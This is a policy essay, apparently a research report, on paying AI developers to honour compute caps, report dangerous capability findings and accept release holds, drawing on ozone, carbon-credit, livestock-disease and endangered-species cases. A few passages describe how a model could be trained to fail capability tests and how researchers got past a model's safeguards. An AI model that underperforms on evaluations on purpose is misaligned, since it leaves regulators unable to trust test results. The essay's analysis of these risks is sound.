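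*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) narrowed the search for the source by using measurements from stations closer to the factories, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where the gas arrived in plumes of polluted air. According to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*, emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, or 40% to 60% of the global increase. The origin of the rest of the increase is unknown because much of the world has no such stations.

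Global emissions then fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to roughly their 2008 to 2012 level. NOAA (2021), the American agency that runs the Mauna Loa measurements, attributes about 60% of the decline (plus or minus 30 percentage points) to eastern China. Its evidence also suggests that production there was already falling during 2017 and 2018. The discovery became public only in May 2018, so the inspections that followed may not explain the whole decline.

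### Paid companies or newcomers

If companies that took the Fund's money had secretly restarted production, that would be partial hiding. If other people had set up new factories, the payments would have worked on the companies that received them but not reached anyone else. The known cases suggest that newcomers were responsible. The Government of China's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019) describes three illegal sites, one behind a seafood workshop and the others in unused buildings belonging to a machinery company and a resin maker.

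These sites account for very little of the gas, however. Inspectors found 43 tonnes of CFC-11 and about 250 tonnes of raw material there. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, estimates illegal production at 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year, which is far more than the increase in emissions because most CFC-11 stays in the foam for decades. A stock found on one day isn't a year's output, but three small workshops seem unlikely to have made that much. TEAP (2019), a report by the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, considered both small workshops and large HCFC-22 plants as possible sources. The Fund pays the kind of company that owns these large plants, so some paid companies may have cheated.

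Some buyers of CFC-11 may also have accepted money to stop using it and then gone back to it. The same group's investigators got 18 companies in ten provinces to confirm that they used the chemical in foam, and the Fund had paid to convert China's foam industry away from it. Nobody has published a comparison of those 18 companies with the ones the Fund paid.

The motive for the illegal production is clearer. Feng, in *Ozone-depleting substances test China's commitment to global treaty*, reports that some foam makers blamed the scarcity and rising price of HCFC-141b, the main legal substitute, which China was also phasing out. Restricting one chemical had made it more profitable to produce another illegally. A compute cap could have a similar effect, because a secret model would be worth more if fewer companies were training new ones. Penalties in China did little to offset this incentive.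 According to the Government of China, inspectors visited 1,172 companies in 2018 and fined six of them a total of 1.4 million yuan, or about 233,000 yuan each.

### Credits for destroying a waste gas

HFC-23 is a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. It warms the climate 14,700 times as much as carbon dioxide, and a factory can destroy it cheaply by burning it. From the mid-2000s the Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations carbon market, gave factories in developing countries credits for destroying HFC-23. Companies in richer countries bought the credits to meet their climate targets.

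In the carbon market, one tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Suppose a factory made 1,000 tonnes of refrigerant and produced 30 tonnes of HFC-23 (3%) as waste. Destroying that waste would earn 351,000 credits, worth about €3.5 million at €10 each. If an engineer improved the process and halved the waste, the factory would lose half of that income.

Wara (2007), in *Is the global carbon market working?*, calculated that producers could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant. Paying directly for the equipment would have cost about €100 million, while the credits would cost up to €4.7 billion. The market's officials had foreseen part of the problem, so they admitted only factories that had been operating in the early 2000s and limited both the refrigerant output and the rate of waste that could earn credits.

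Schneider (2011) studied these projects and found signs that factories still adjusted their production to the credits. Some made refrigerant up to the eligible limit, and some produced less waste gas during periods when they could earn nothing for destroying it. Stronger evidence came from Russia, where a related scheme had looser limits. Schneider and Kollmuss (2015) found that every Russian project destroying HFC-23 or another potent gas, SF<sub>6</sub>, increased its waste gas to unprecedented levels once extra waste could earn extra credits. Differences between factories cannot explain the increase, because the same factories had produced less before.

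The European Union, the main buyer, stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in 2013. For several years afterwards, China subsidised the running costs of destroying the gas, while India ordered its producers in 2016 to destroy it at their own expense. If both countries' reports were right, global emissions should have almost disappeared. But Stanley and colleagues (2020) found from air measurements that 2018 emissions were the highest on record, at about 15,900 tonnes. The Environmental Investigation Agency cites an estimate of 17,200 tonnes for 2019, nearly eight times the 2,200 expected from countries' reports.

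The gap has narrowed only slightly. TEAP's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026) puts emissions at about 14,000 tonnes a year from 2022 to 2024. For 2024, countries reported producing 23,809 tonnes of HFC-23 as a by-product and releasing 1,003, which would mean they kept 96% of it out of the air. Other known sources add between 500 and 2,500 tonnes. If the production figure is right and no other sources are missing, factories released about half of the gas. Alternatively, some countries may have factories or processes they don't report.

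The end of the credits does not fully explain why factories released HFC-23. Simmonds and colleagues (2018) found that emissions fell to under 10,000 tonnes in 2009 and rose to about 14,500 by 2014, so much of the increase probably came while factories could still earn credits. Factories built too late to qualify had never earned any, and China's subsidy replaced part of the income that other factories lost. In the 2013 deal to phase out HCFCs, China also promised only its "best efforts" to manage by-products, according to UN News' *UN to support China in ending production of ozone-depleting substances by 2030*. Still, the owners of HCFC-22 plants are mostly large, known companies, and many have received money from at least one scheme. HFC-23 is therefore a more worrying case than CFC-11 for anyone who expects payment to produce honest reports.

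### Closing Russia's CFC factories

Russia offers a more encouraging example. As an industrialised country, it had to stop making CFCs by 1996 and could not claim from the Multilateral Fund, but its factories kept producing. Smugglers sold their CFCs in the United States and Western Europe, often labelled as recycled material, which was legal to trade. In 1998 donor countries agreed to pay, through the World Bank, for closing the factories. All seven plants making CFCs and halons had stopped by the end of 2000.

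Russian supplies to the black market then mostly stopped. The payment was part of the reason, since a legal ban alone had failed for several years. Customs officers had also become better at spotting false labels, and American drivers were scrapping the old cars whose air conditioners needed CFCs. Smugglers also turned to factories in Asia, so the effect on illegal trade worldwide was smaller than the effect on trade from Russia.

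The donors had advantages that HFC-23 buyers lacked. They dealt with a few large factories that were easy to find, and they paid for permanent closure instead of for each tonne of gas. Owners therefore could not earn more by producing more, and had no equipment left to restart when the payments ended.

### Applying the evidence to a compute cap

A government that pays developers to use less computing needs a baseline, meaning the amount they would otherwise have used. The Russian HFC-23 projects show why the baseline should come from a period that ended before anyone expected payment. Setting such a baseline is harder for AI than for refrigerants because computing use grows so fast. A developer that used 100 units last year might legitimately have used 250 this year, so last year's figure would leave it badly underpaid. The government could raise every developer's baseline by the same percentage,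 based on total chip sales. No developer could then gain much by running pointless jobs, although the fastest-growing companies would still be underpaid.

Chemical regulators could also check the reports against measurements of the air. Gas from a hidden factory mixes into the atmosphere, where anyone with the right instruments can measure it. Hidden training leaves no comparable trace. Even so, scientists took more than five years to publish evidence of the new CFC-11, and nobody has yet explained most of the HFC-23. In July 2026 the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026) announced pilot projects to improve atmospheric monitoring, almost two decades after the last Chinese CFC factories closed.

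A rule like AI Futures Project's would require very precise measurements. If auditors measured customer service to within 5%, a developer required to devote 70% of its computing to customers might devote only 66.5%. Moving the missing 3.5 points to capabilities research would increase that research by 70%. A regulator would need either better measurements, for which several technical methods exist, or a margin of safety in the required shares.

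Developers outside the payment scheme need as much attention as those inside it. A conditional payment cannot deter a company that was never due to receive one, and a cap makes secret research more valuable to that company. After 2018, China responded to illegal CFC-11 production partly by monitoring the raw material, carbon tetrachloride. It began installing meters at every factory that produced the chemical and kept inspectors at all 16. For AI, the equivalent would be monitoring chip sellers and cloud providers as well as known developers. Paid developers might help, since they lose most if an outsider overtakes them. In China, ten legal producers of HCFC-22 set up a fund offering 50,000 to 500,000 yuan for reports of illegal production.

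Ending the payments would be riskier with AI developers than it was with Russia's factories. A developer under a compute cap still has its chips and staff, and could return to research within days. The government could prevent this by buying the chips, but the developer would then lose the customer revenue that makes the cap tolerable. Without buying them, the government would have to keep paying for as long as it wanted the cap to hold.

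The payments might also have to grow over time. Calero argues that chips and algorithms keep improving during a slowdown, so a developer that breaks the cap after three years makes a bigger leap than one that breaks it after three months. In the earlier example of partial hiding, with a detection probability of 0.4 and a penalty of 50, a developer that stood to gain 100 needed a payment of 100 to stay honest. If the gain doubled to 200, the necessary payment would rise to 250. If a government fixed its payments at the start, they could therefore stop deterring concealment just as hidden research became most dangerous.

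## Paying for the report of a dangerous finding

A compute cap applies to a developer regardless of what its models can do. Other restrictions would apply only after a finding, such as a test showing that a new model can break into computer systems without human help. If the government responds to that finding by delaying the model's release, the developer gains by hiding the result. The developer can also avoid getting such a result by running a weak test or no test.

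### The choice not to know

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its new model has a dangerous capability. A proper test costs $2 million, and reporting a finding leads to a restriction that costs $100 million. If the developer skips the test and the capability exists, there is a 10% chance that somebody discovers it later. The developer then faces the same restriction and a $200 million penalty. On average, skipping the test therefore costs $9 million (0.3 × 0.1 × $300 million), while testing and reporting honestly costs $32 million ($2 million + 0.3 × $100 million).

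Testing also leaves records and witnesses, which might raise the chance of detection from 10% to 20%. A developer that has found the capability then expects to lose 0.2 × 300 = $60 million by hiding it, so a payment of $40 million is enough to make it report. Persuading a developer to run the test takes a payment of about $77 million. If the payment were $50 million, developers that already had findings would report them, but others would still avoid testing.

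Economists have studied the same choice among landowners, who may face restrictions if somebody finds an endangered species on their land. Polasky and Doremus (1998), in *When the Truth Hurts*, conclude that owners are unlikely to help collect information if the government has to prove harm before it can restrict them. Polasky, Doremus and Rettig (1997), in *Endangered Species Conservation on Private Land*, say that owners also have reason to keep officials off their land and to make it less suitable for wildlife, and that compensation would correct many of these incentives. Wagner (2004), in *Commons Ignorance*, finds the problem throughout environmental law, which rarely requires companies to assess the harm they might do and tends to regulate them more if they assess it.

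The burden of proof also affects whether AI developers test their models for danger. If a developer may release any model that nobody has shown to be dangerous, it gains by not testing. Requiring models to pass a test before release removes that gain, because an untested model stays off the market. But a developer can still gain by running a weak test, and the requirement doesn't cover models it keeps for its own use.

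### Penalties for companies that do not look

In the 1990s, the Coors brewery in Colorado conducted an expensive review of its own operations and found that spilled beer was giving off illegal ethanol fumes. The state health department then sought more than $1 million in fines, although it would never have known about the fumes without the review. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, use the case to explain why companies audit themselves less than they should.

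In their model, an audit makes it more likely that the regulator will catch the company. Suppose a leak does harm worth 100, and the regulator finds it 30% of the time if the company has audited itself but only 15% of the time if it has not. With a fine of 333, a company that has audited itself expects to pay 100, which equals the harm, while a company that has not expects to pay only 50. The company that has not audited itself therefore has no reason to search for a leak that would cost 60 to fix, even though fixing it would prevent harm worth 100.

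Pfaff and Sanchirico's remedy is a higher fine for companies that did not audit themselves, 667 in this case. The regulator may not know which companies did, but it can use how it caught a company as a clue. Suppose inspectors find incriminating documents at 70% of the companies they catch that had audited themselves, and at 20% of those that had not. If the fine is 133 with documents and 800 without, the expected fine is 100 for both kinds of company, so skipping the audit no longer lowers it.

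This reverses the usual practice in criminal law, which punishes people more severely if they knew what they were doing. An AI developer whose files showed that it knew its model was dangerous would get a lighter penalty than one with no test records. Voters might find that hard to accept after an accident. A developer could also fill its files with records of sham tests.

The US Environmental Protection Agency instead lowers fines for companies that report their own violations. Under its 1995 policy, a company that found a violation through regular audits, disclosed it within 10 days and corrected it within 60 could avoid the whole punitive part of the fine. Pfaff and Sanchirico warned that companies might disclose minor violations to distract attention from serious ones. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), they later found that the violations companies disclosed were typically less serious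 than those the agency found itself, and more often concerned paperwork than pollution. The policy excluded violations that caused serious harm, which probably explains part of the difference. Still, a regulator that lowered penalties for AI developers in the same way might receive many reports and learn little about the most dangerous models.

### Sheep farmers and the scrapie payment

The closest measured evidence on paying for reports of dangerous findings comes from livestock disease. A farmer who reports a sick animal may lose it, and sometimes the rest of the herd, while one who says nothing may be able to sell it. Governments have therefore paid farmers for destroyed animals.

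In *Animal disease incidence and indemnity eradication programs* (2000), Kuchler and Hamm studied American payments for scrapie, a fatal brain disease of sheep that takes months or years to show symptoms. From 1952 the government paid $75 for an infected pedigree sheep and $25 for any other. It raised these amounts to $90 and $40 in the late 1970s, and from 1979 paid two-thirds of the animal's appraised value, up to $300 for a pedigree sheep. Kuchler and Hamm compared each year's maximum payment with the market price of lambs and counted laboratory-confirmed cases.

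A 1% rise in the payment relative to the lamb price led to about 1.75% more confirmed cases the following year. At that rate, a 10% rise would bring 18% more cases at first, and about 38% more once farmers had fully adjusted. The response was slightly weaker, at 1.55%, in years when reporting one sick sheep meant losing the whole flock. In 1993 the government offered the payment for the last time, and the number of cases more than doubled from the year before.

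These results are good evidence that farmers found or reported more cases when the payment rose, but not that the payment reduced the disease. The study has only one national figure for each year and no count of hidden cases. Scrapie was still spreading when the programme ended, either because the payment was too low or because no payment could have eradicated the disease. Kuchler and Hamm pointed out that a high payment could tempt farmers to breed or infect animals to sell to the government. They thought this unlikely for scrapie, because even scientists did not know how it spread.

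If farmers report fewer sick animals while the payment is steady or rising, sick animals are probably becoming rarer. If the payment is falling too, farmers may have stopped looking for them.

### One payment for two purposes

A government wants farmers to take precautions before an infection and to report quickly after one. Gramig, Horan and Wolf (2008), in *Livestock Disease Indemnity Design When Moral Hazard is Followed by Adverse Selection*, explain why a single payment cannot get them to do both. If the payment covers every loss, a farmer has no reason to hide an infection. But a farmer who spends money on precautions and keeps the herd healthy then ends up poorer than one who spends nothing and whose herd gets infected.

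Suppose a herd is worth 100, and precautions costing 5 reduce the chance of infection from 20% to 10%. A farmer who hides an infection can sell the animals for 60 on average, so the government must pay at least 60 for a report. If it pays 60, an infection costs the farmer only 40, and reducing the chance of one by 10 percentage points is worth 4, less than the precautions cost. The farmer gains from taking precautions only if the payment is below 50, so no single payment can encourage both precautions and reporting.

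Gramig and colleagues solve this by adding a penalty for not reporting. If officials catch three hidden infections in ten and fine the farmer 50 each time, hiding an infection is worth an average of 45 instead of 60. A payment of 48 is then high enough to get the farmer to report, but low enough that precautions are still worthwhile. They would also pay less as the infected share of the herd rises, because a widespread infection suggests that the farmer was careless. They make an exception for extremely contagious diseases such as bird flu, which can spread widely even on a careful farm. Their analysis is theoretical and does not test these payments on actual farms.

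Some European countries already pay farmers less when they wait to report disease. After epidemics of swine fever and foot-and-mouth disease, Belgium and the Netherlands stopped paying for dead animals and began paying only part of the value of sick ones. For bird flu, the British government similarly pays for healthy birds it kills to contain an outbreak, but pays nothing for birds that are already sick or dead.

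If 500 birds in a flock of 10,000 are sick on the first day and the number doubles daily, a farmer who calls the vet at once can claim £47,500, at £5 per healthy bird. Waiting until the third day reduces the claim to £40,000, and waiting until the fifth reduces it to £10,000. Officials don't have to establish when the farmer first suspected the disease, because the payment depends on the number of healthy birds. A farmer who reports promptly can still lose money if officials are slow to arrive. In October 2022 the British government reduced that risk by counting healthy birds at the start of a planned cull instead of at the end. Bird flu is a fairly easy test for such a rule, since thousands of dead chickens are hard to hide.

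### Bird flu on American farms

The United States has tried to get farms to take precautions against disease by making them a condition of payment. It introduced this condition for bird flu in 2016 (Tonsor and Schulz, 2018). Many farms still had repeated outbreaks. According to Agri-Pulse's *USDA to require biosecurity audits for poultry operations*, farms infected more than once had received over $365 million of the nearly $1.1 billion paid, about a third. Some of them may have been careless, but others may just have been near lakes full of wild birds.

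In December 2024 an interim rule from APHIS (2024), the federal animal health agency, tightened the condition. To be eligible for payment again, a commercial poultry farm that has had an outbreak must pass a biosecurity audit before it restocks. The audits also cover commercial farms in a buffer zone extending at least seven kilometres around an infected area (APHIS, 2025). In February 2025 the agriculture department promised poultry farmers up to $400 million in extra relief, along with up to $500 million for biosecurity.

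With such a condition, a high payment can encourage precautions. In the earlier example, a careless farmer who hides infections loses 8 a year on average, from a 20% chance of losing 40. If the government pays 75, but only to farmers who took precautions, a careful farmer loses 7.5, including the cost of the precautions. But farmers who know they would fail the audit have no reason to report. This could matter a great deal for a disease that is easy to conceal, though it matters little for chickens dying of bird flu.

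Bird flu in dairy cows is easier to conceal because the cows generally recover, so a farmer could wait for an infection to pass and keep selling milk from healthy cows. By the end of 2024 officials had confirmed it in 913 herds across 16 states, including 697 herds in California. From mid-2024 the government offered farms with a confirmed infection about 90% of the value of the milk they lost. In December 2024 it also ordered raw milk samples to be collected and tested, so that detection would depend less on farmers reporting infections. Because the two measures came within months of each other while the virus was spreading, the case numbers do not show how the payment affected reporting.

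### African swine fever in China

Chinese pig farmers, like Canadian gun owners, had reason to doubt that they would receive the money they were promised. African swine fever, which is harmless to people but kills most of the pigs it infects, appeared in China in August 2018. The government ordered farmers to cull pigs around each outbreak, and in September it raised the maximum payment from 800 to 1,200 yuan per pig. Local governments had to pay between 20% and 60% of the compensation, depending on the region.

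Each confirmed outbreak therefore embarrassed local officials and cost them money. Farmers told journalists that officials refused to test their pigs and that compensation arrived late or never. Many sold their pigs at the first sign of illness, which helped spread the virus. In February 2019 the Dawu company in Hebei province published pictures of its dead pigs online after failing to get local officials to confirm an outbreak. The agriculture ministry confirmed it within days. Officials reported culling about 1.2 million pigs in the first year or so of the epidemic, yet the national herd shrank by more than 100 million during 2019.

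Farmers who sold early or chose not to restock account for part of that gap, and nobody can say how many would have reported if the money had been reliable. But the case also shows that a government agency may find fewer dangers if it has to pay compensation for the ones it finds. Kuchler and Hamm describe a similar problem in the United States, where until 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency had to compensate the owners of any pesticide it withdrew in an emergency. The body that tests AI models should therefore not have to pay developers from its own budget.

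### Woodpeckers and early logging

American landowners have faced the opposite arrangement, in which a finding brings a restriction and no compensation. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 makes it illegal to kill a protected animal or damage its habitat. The restriction applies to a private forest only once the animal lives there, so an owner can legally cut down trees that would suit a protected bird but have not yet attracted one.

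The red-cockaded woodpecker of the southeastern United States nests in pines that are usually more than 70 years old. Protecting one colony's habitat could cost a landowner $30,000 to $200,000 in lost timber. Bean (1998), in *The Endangered Species Act and Private Land*, was among those who described owners cutting mature pines to keep the birds away. The best-known of these owners was Ben Cone of North Carolina, who was barred from logging about 1,500 of his 7,200 acres. On the rest of his land, he began cutting trees when they were 40 years old instead of 80.

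To find out how common this was, Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, examined 1,199 plots of private pine forest in North Carolina between 1984 and 1990. They compared logging on plots near many woodpecker colonies with logging on plots near few or none, allowing for the age, species and value of the trees. The chance that an owner would cut a 50-year-old stand during those six years was 44.1% with no colonies within 15 miles and 50.9% with 171. Owners near many colonies also cut their trees about three years younger on average, perhaps because a few of them cut much earlier, as Cone did.

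Lueck and Michael estimate that the extra logging removed enough forest for 25 to 76 colonies. For comparison, private land in the Sandhills, the part of the state with the most woodpeckers, had 84 colonies in the early 1980s. The effect was statistically significant when they counted colonies within 10 or 15 miles, but not within five. Most of the plots with many colonies nearby were in the Sandhills, so something else about logging there could explain part of the difference. The law also stopped owners from cutting trees where woodpeckers already lived, and Lueck and Michael could not tell whether it saved more habitat than it destroyed.

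List, Margolis and Osgood (2006) found similar behaviour around Tucson, Arizona, where the protected bird was a pygmy owl. Landowners built about a year sooner than they otherwise would have on land the government was considering as owl habitat. The price of that land fell when the government published its map of the habitat, which suggests buyers expected the restrictions to be costly.

### Safe harbour agreements

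In 1995 the government began offering safe harbour agreements to forest owners in the Sandhills. An owner promises to protect the woodpeckers already on the land, and in return the government promises not to add restrictions if more arrive. By 2015 more than 600 landowners in 26 states had enrolled 5.2 million acres under such agreements, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Fish and Wildlife Service and Partners Celebrate 20th Anniversary* (2015).

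Early logging seems to have declined at around the same time. Lueck and Michael (2004), in *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act*, surveyed 530 landowners in North Carolina and found little sign of early logging between 1993 and 1997. Safe harbour agreements can't explain all of the decline, since the government had already proposed in 1992 to halve the area of old pine it required for each colony. The survey also left out timber companies, which the earlier study had included.

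*Perverse Incentives and Safe Harbors in the Endangered Species Act* (Byl 2019) provides better evidence by comparing logging on enrolled land with logging on similar land outside the programme. Owners who joined were 7 to 13 percentage points less likely to log. However, joining was voluntary, and those who joined may have been less interested in logging from the start. Byl's methods reduce this problem but do not eliminate it.

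These agreements also differ from compensation because they give the owner a promise about future rules instead of cash. The case for paying landowners rests mostly on theory. For example, *Takings, Compensation and Endangered Species Protection on Private Lands* (Innes, Polasky and Tschirhart, 1998) argues that compensation affects owners' willingness to collect and share information about their land. For AI, the nearest equivalent to a safe harbour would be a limit, announced in advance, on how long a reported finding can delay a model's release. That might encourage reports at no cost to the treasury, but when the limit expired, the government would have to allow the release even if the danger remained, or pay to extend the delay.

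### A rule for one dangerous capability

Suppose a government requires developers to have outside testers check whether each new frontier model can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. The test must take place before the developer uses the model, and the developer must report a positive result within three days. A developer that releases or uses an untested model pays a $20 million penalty. With the figures from the first example, the payments could be as follows.

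| When the developer reports | Payment ($ million) | Cost of reporting after payment | Expected cost of hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 3 days, before anyone uses the model | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Within 30 days, after use inside the company only | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| Later, but before any harm | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| After the model has caused harm | 0 | 100 | 150 |

The payment rewards faster reporting, as the British rule for poultry does, but it cannot fall too far with delay. If a developer that missed the first two deadlines received only $30 million, reporting would cost it $70 million and hiding only $60 million, so it would hide the finding. Once the model has caused harm, the payment can fall to zero if the harm makes detection more likely, as in the table, where the assumed chance of detection rises from 20% to 50%.

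With a payment of $60 million, testing and reporting promptly costs the developer an average of $14 million, against $9 million for skipping the test. If the regulator always notices an untested model, the penalty therefore only has to exceed $5 million. The regulator will notice an untested product on sale but may miss a model used only by the developer's own staff.

The rule should also require precautions, such as protecting the model's weights from theft. The government should not allow training to start until the developer has passed an inspection of these precautions. If the inspector checked only after a report, a careless developer would expect to lose the payment and would have a reason not to report, like a farmer who knows the farm would fail its audit.

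Finally, a developer must not profit from a dangerous finding. A payment of $60 million is well below the $100 million that the restriction costs this developer, but another developer, with a model that few customers want, might lose only $30 million. That developer would gain $30 million from a positive result, and it could get one by training the model on hacking exercises. The government could instead pay 60% of the estimated loss, up to $60 million. The second developer would then receive $18 million, but the government would have to estimate the loss.

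### How a model differs from a flock

A developer can influence the result of a capability test in many ways that have no equivalent in a hen's blood test. The result depends on the instructions the model receives, the tools it can use and the number of attempts it has. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of completing a typical hacking task in one attempt. If it gets five independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is 67%. A rule that classed a model as dangerous if it completed at least half of the tasks would restrict this model if it had five attempts at each task, but not if it had only one. The developer might also predict which kinds of task the test will include and train the model to fail them.

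Outside testers can limit this by choosing the number of attempts themselves, keeping some tasks secret and retesting the model without warning. The government could also pay the $2 million cost of thorough testing, whatever the result. The developer would then have no financial reason to prefer a cheaper test, though it would still prefer a negative result.

Disease makes an animal less valuable, while a dangerous capability may make a model more valuable. A sick cow gives less milk, so the farmer has some reason to prevent infection even without a government programme. A model that can break into networks is probably also very good at writing and repairing software, which customers will pay for. Precautions against the capability could therefore cost a developer far more than cleaning boots and closing barns costs a farmer.

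The comparison with woodpeckers also fails because a developer that removes a dangerous capability before the test has done what the regulator wanted, whereas an owner who cuts down old pines before a bird arrives destroys what the law is meant to protect. But a model that has lost the capability may get the same score as one that has merely learned to fail the test, so the regulator may not be able to tell them apart by their scores.

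Results would also be harder to judge because there are so few developers. Kuchler and Hamm had 41 years of cases from sheep farmers across the country. Five developers might report two dangerous findings one year and none the next by chance, so the regulator could not use the trend in reports to tell whether the payment was working. It would learn more by retesting a random selection of models that developers had declared safe and counting the dangerous capabilities they had missed or not reported.

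## Paying for a delayed release

Release holds are the only mandated restriction that leading AI developers have faced. In June 2026 the US government restricted new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither company is known to have requested or received compensation.

### The holds of June 2026

In an executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House told federal agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers could show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before giving them to other partners. Developers would get confidentiality and a say in who else has early access, but no money. The order rules out any licensing requirement and creates no rights enforceable in court.

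Ten days later the Commerce Department turned to a mandatory order. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. On 12 June it received a letter ordering it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no quick way to check its customers' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

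Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports the government's account that officials acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Anthropic replies in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that much weaker models found the same vulnerabilities.

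The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls this a fragile truce. The terms were private, but Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Anthropic also offered the government early access, staff and a large allocation of computing power for testing, so if either side compensated the other, it was the developer.

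OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. The request came from the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science policy, according to Stan (2026) in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and expected to stagger the release, but it had not expected to need government approval for each customer or to start with only about 20 of them, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI called the limit a short-term step that should not become the default.

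Legion, a start-up that makes software for lawyers, sued the government over the loss of Fable 5. Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable* reports that Legion told the court each day without the model made it less able to survive. But Legion asked the judge to cancel the order, not to award it money, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic's share prospectus lists the June controls as something that could happen again and damage its reputation. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) mentions no claim for compensation in the prospectus.

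### What the holds taught developers

Both companies had let officials examine their models before release, and both faced restrictions anyway. Other developers might conclude that sharing a model early brings scrutiny but no protection. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing results with federal testers if those results can lead to enforcement. It recommends that review thresholds not depend on what companies volunteer.

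R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* quotes Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, two critics of AI regulation, who wrote that companies will "slow-walk new models" if officials keep issuing unexplained orders. A company that delays a release may simply be cautious, but it may also keep using the finished model internally, where outsiders are least able to learn what it can do. This is still only a prediction, and nobody has shown that either company has disclosed less since June.

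Government secrecy makes the problem worse. Commerce appears to have used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* explains that such letters usually concern sales of chip technology to particular buyers in China, and that one covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented. The government has also kept secret its early-access framework, which officials reportedly finished in early August, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. A developer therefore cannot predict what it would lose by reporting, and will probably assume the worst.

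The bills in Congress would make the process more regular, but Hashim and colleagues, who compare the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE bills, mention no compensation for a developer whose model the government holds back.

Accounts of Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days do not mention payment either. The wait would apply to using a much stronger model to build its successor. The developer could still sell the model in the meantime, so the wait would cost it far less than a release hold of the same length.

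### When US law requires payment

A developer can sometimes claim compensation even if a statute doesn't mention it. The Takings Clause of the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation". If the government physically seizes property, it nearly always has to pay, as it did after taking over coal mines to prevent strikes during the Second World War.

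A rule that leaves the property with its owner is harder to challenge. Courts treat it as an automatic taking if it removes all economic use of the property. Otherwise they apply the test from Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City (1978). The city had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower on top of the station because the building was a landmark. The Supreme Court considered how much the owner lost, whether the rule upset the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and the character of the government's action. The owner lost the case. It could still run the station as before, and the city let it transfer unused building rights to nearby plots, which the court counted in the city's favour.

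Temporary bans rarely qualify as takings. Between 1981 and 1984, a regional agency stopped most building around Lake Tahoe while it wrote a plan to protect the water, and landowners sued. In Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency (2002), the Supreme Court held that a temporary ban on all use is not automatically a taking and that courts should instead apply the Penn Central test, although it suggested that they should be especially sceptical of bans lasting more than a year. The Tahoe ban lasted 32 months, while customers were without Fable 5 for 19 days.

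Anthropic could argue that it had no reason to expect the order, since the president had ruled out a licensing requirement ten days earlier. But Commerce has controlled some software exports for decades, and Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe models under a fair legal process. Courts also defer more to the government on security. During the Second World War, the government closed gold mines to free workers and equipment for copper mining, and the Supreme Court later found that it owed the mine owners nothing.

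A developer might also lose a compensation claim because the order was unlawful. Rozenshtein doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog raises similar objections to a licence requirement aimed at the models themselves. If a court agreed, it would usually cancel the order rather than award compensation, because a compensation claim depends on the government having acted within its powers. For example, in 1986 the Army ordered Tabb Lakes, a Virginia property developer, to stop filling wetlands. Courts found the order invalid about three years later, but in 1993 an appeals court refused to compensate the company for the lost time.

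### Trade secrets given to a regulator

The law protects some of the information a developer gives a regulator better than it protects the right to sell a model. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), Monsanto, a pesticide maker, objected when the Environmental Protection Agency used its test data to approve rivals' products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause. Monsanto had a claim over data it submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised confidentiality, but not over data it submitted later, when it knew the agency might use that data.

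The ruling matters to AI developers because they have few other ways to protect their work. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) explains that copyright probably doesn't cover a model's weights, since a mathematical process produces them, and that many advances in training are too abstract to patent. A trade secret loses its protection once the public knows it. Only one court has struck down a whole statute for taking trade secrets without payment. The statute was a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies disclose their ingredients, and the two judges in the majority gave different reasons.

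| Government action | Strength of a claim for compensation |
|---|---|
| Seizing a developer's chips | Strong |
| Publishing trade secrets after promising to keep them confidential | Fairly strong |
| Publishing trade secrets without such a promise | Uncertain |
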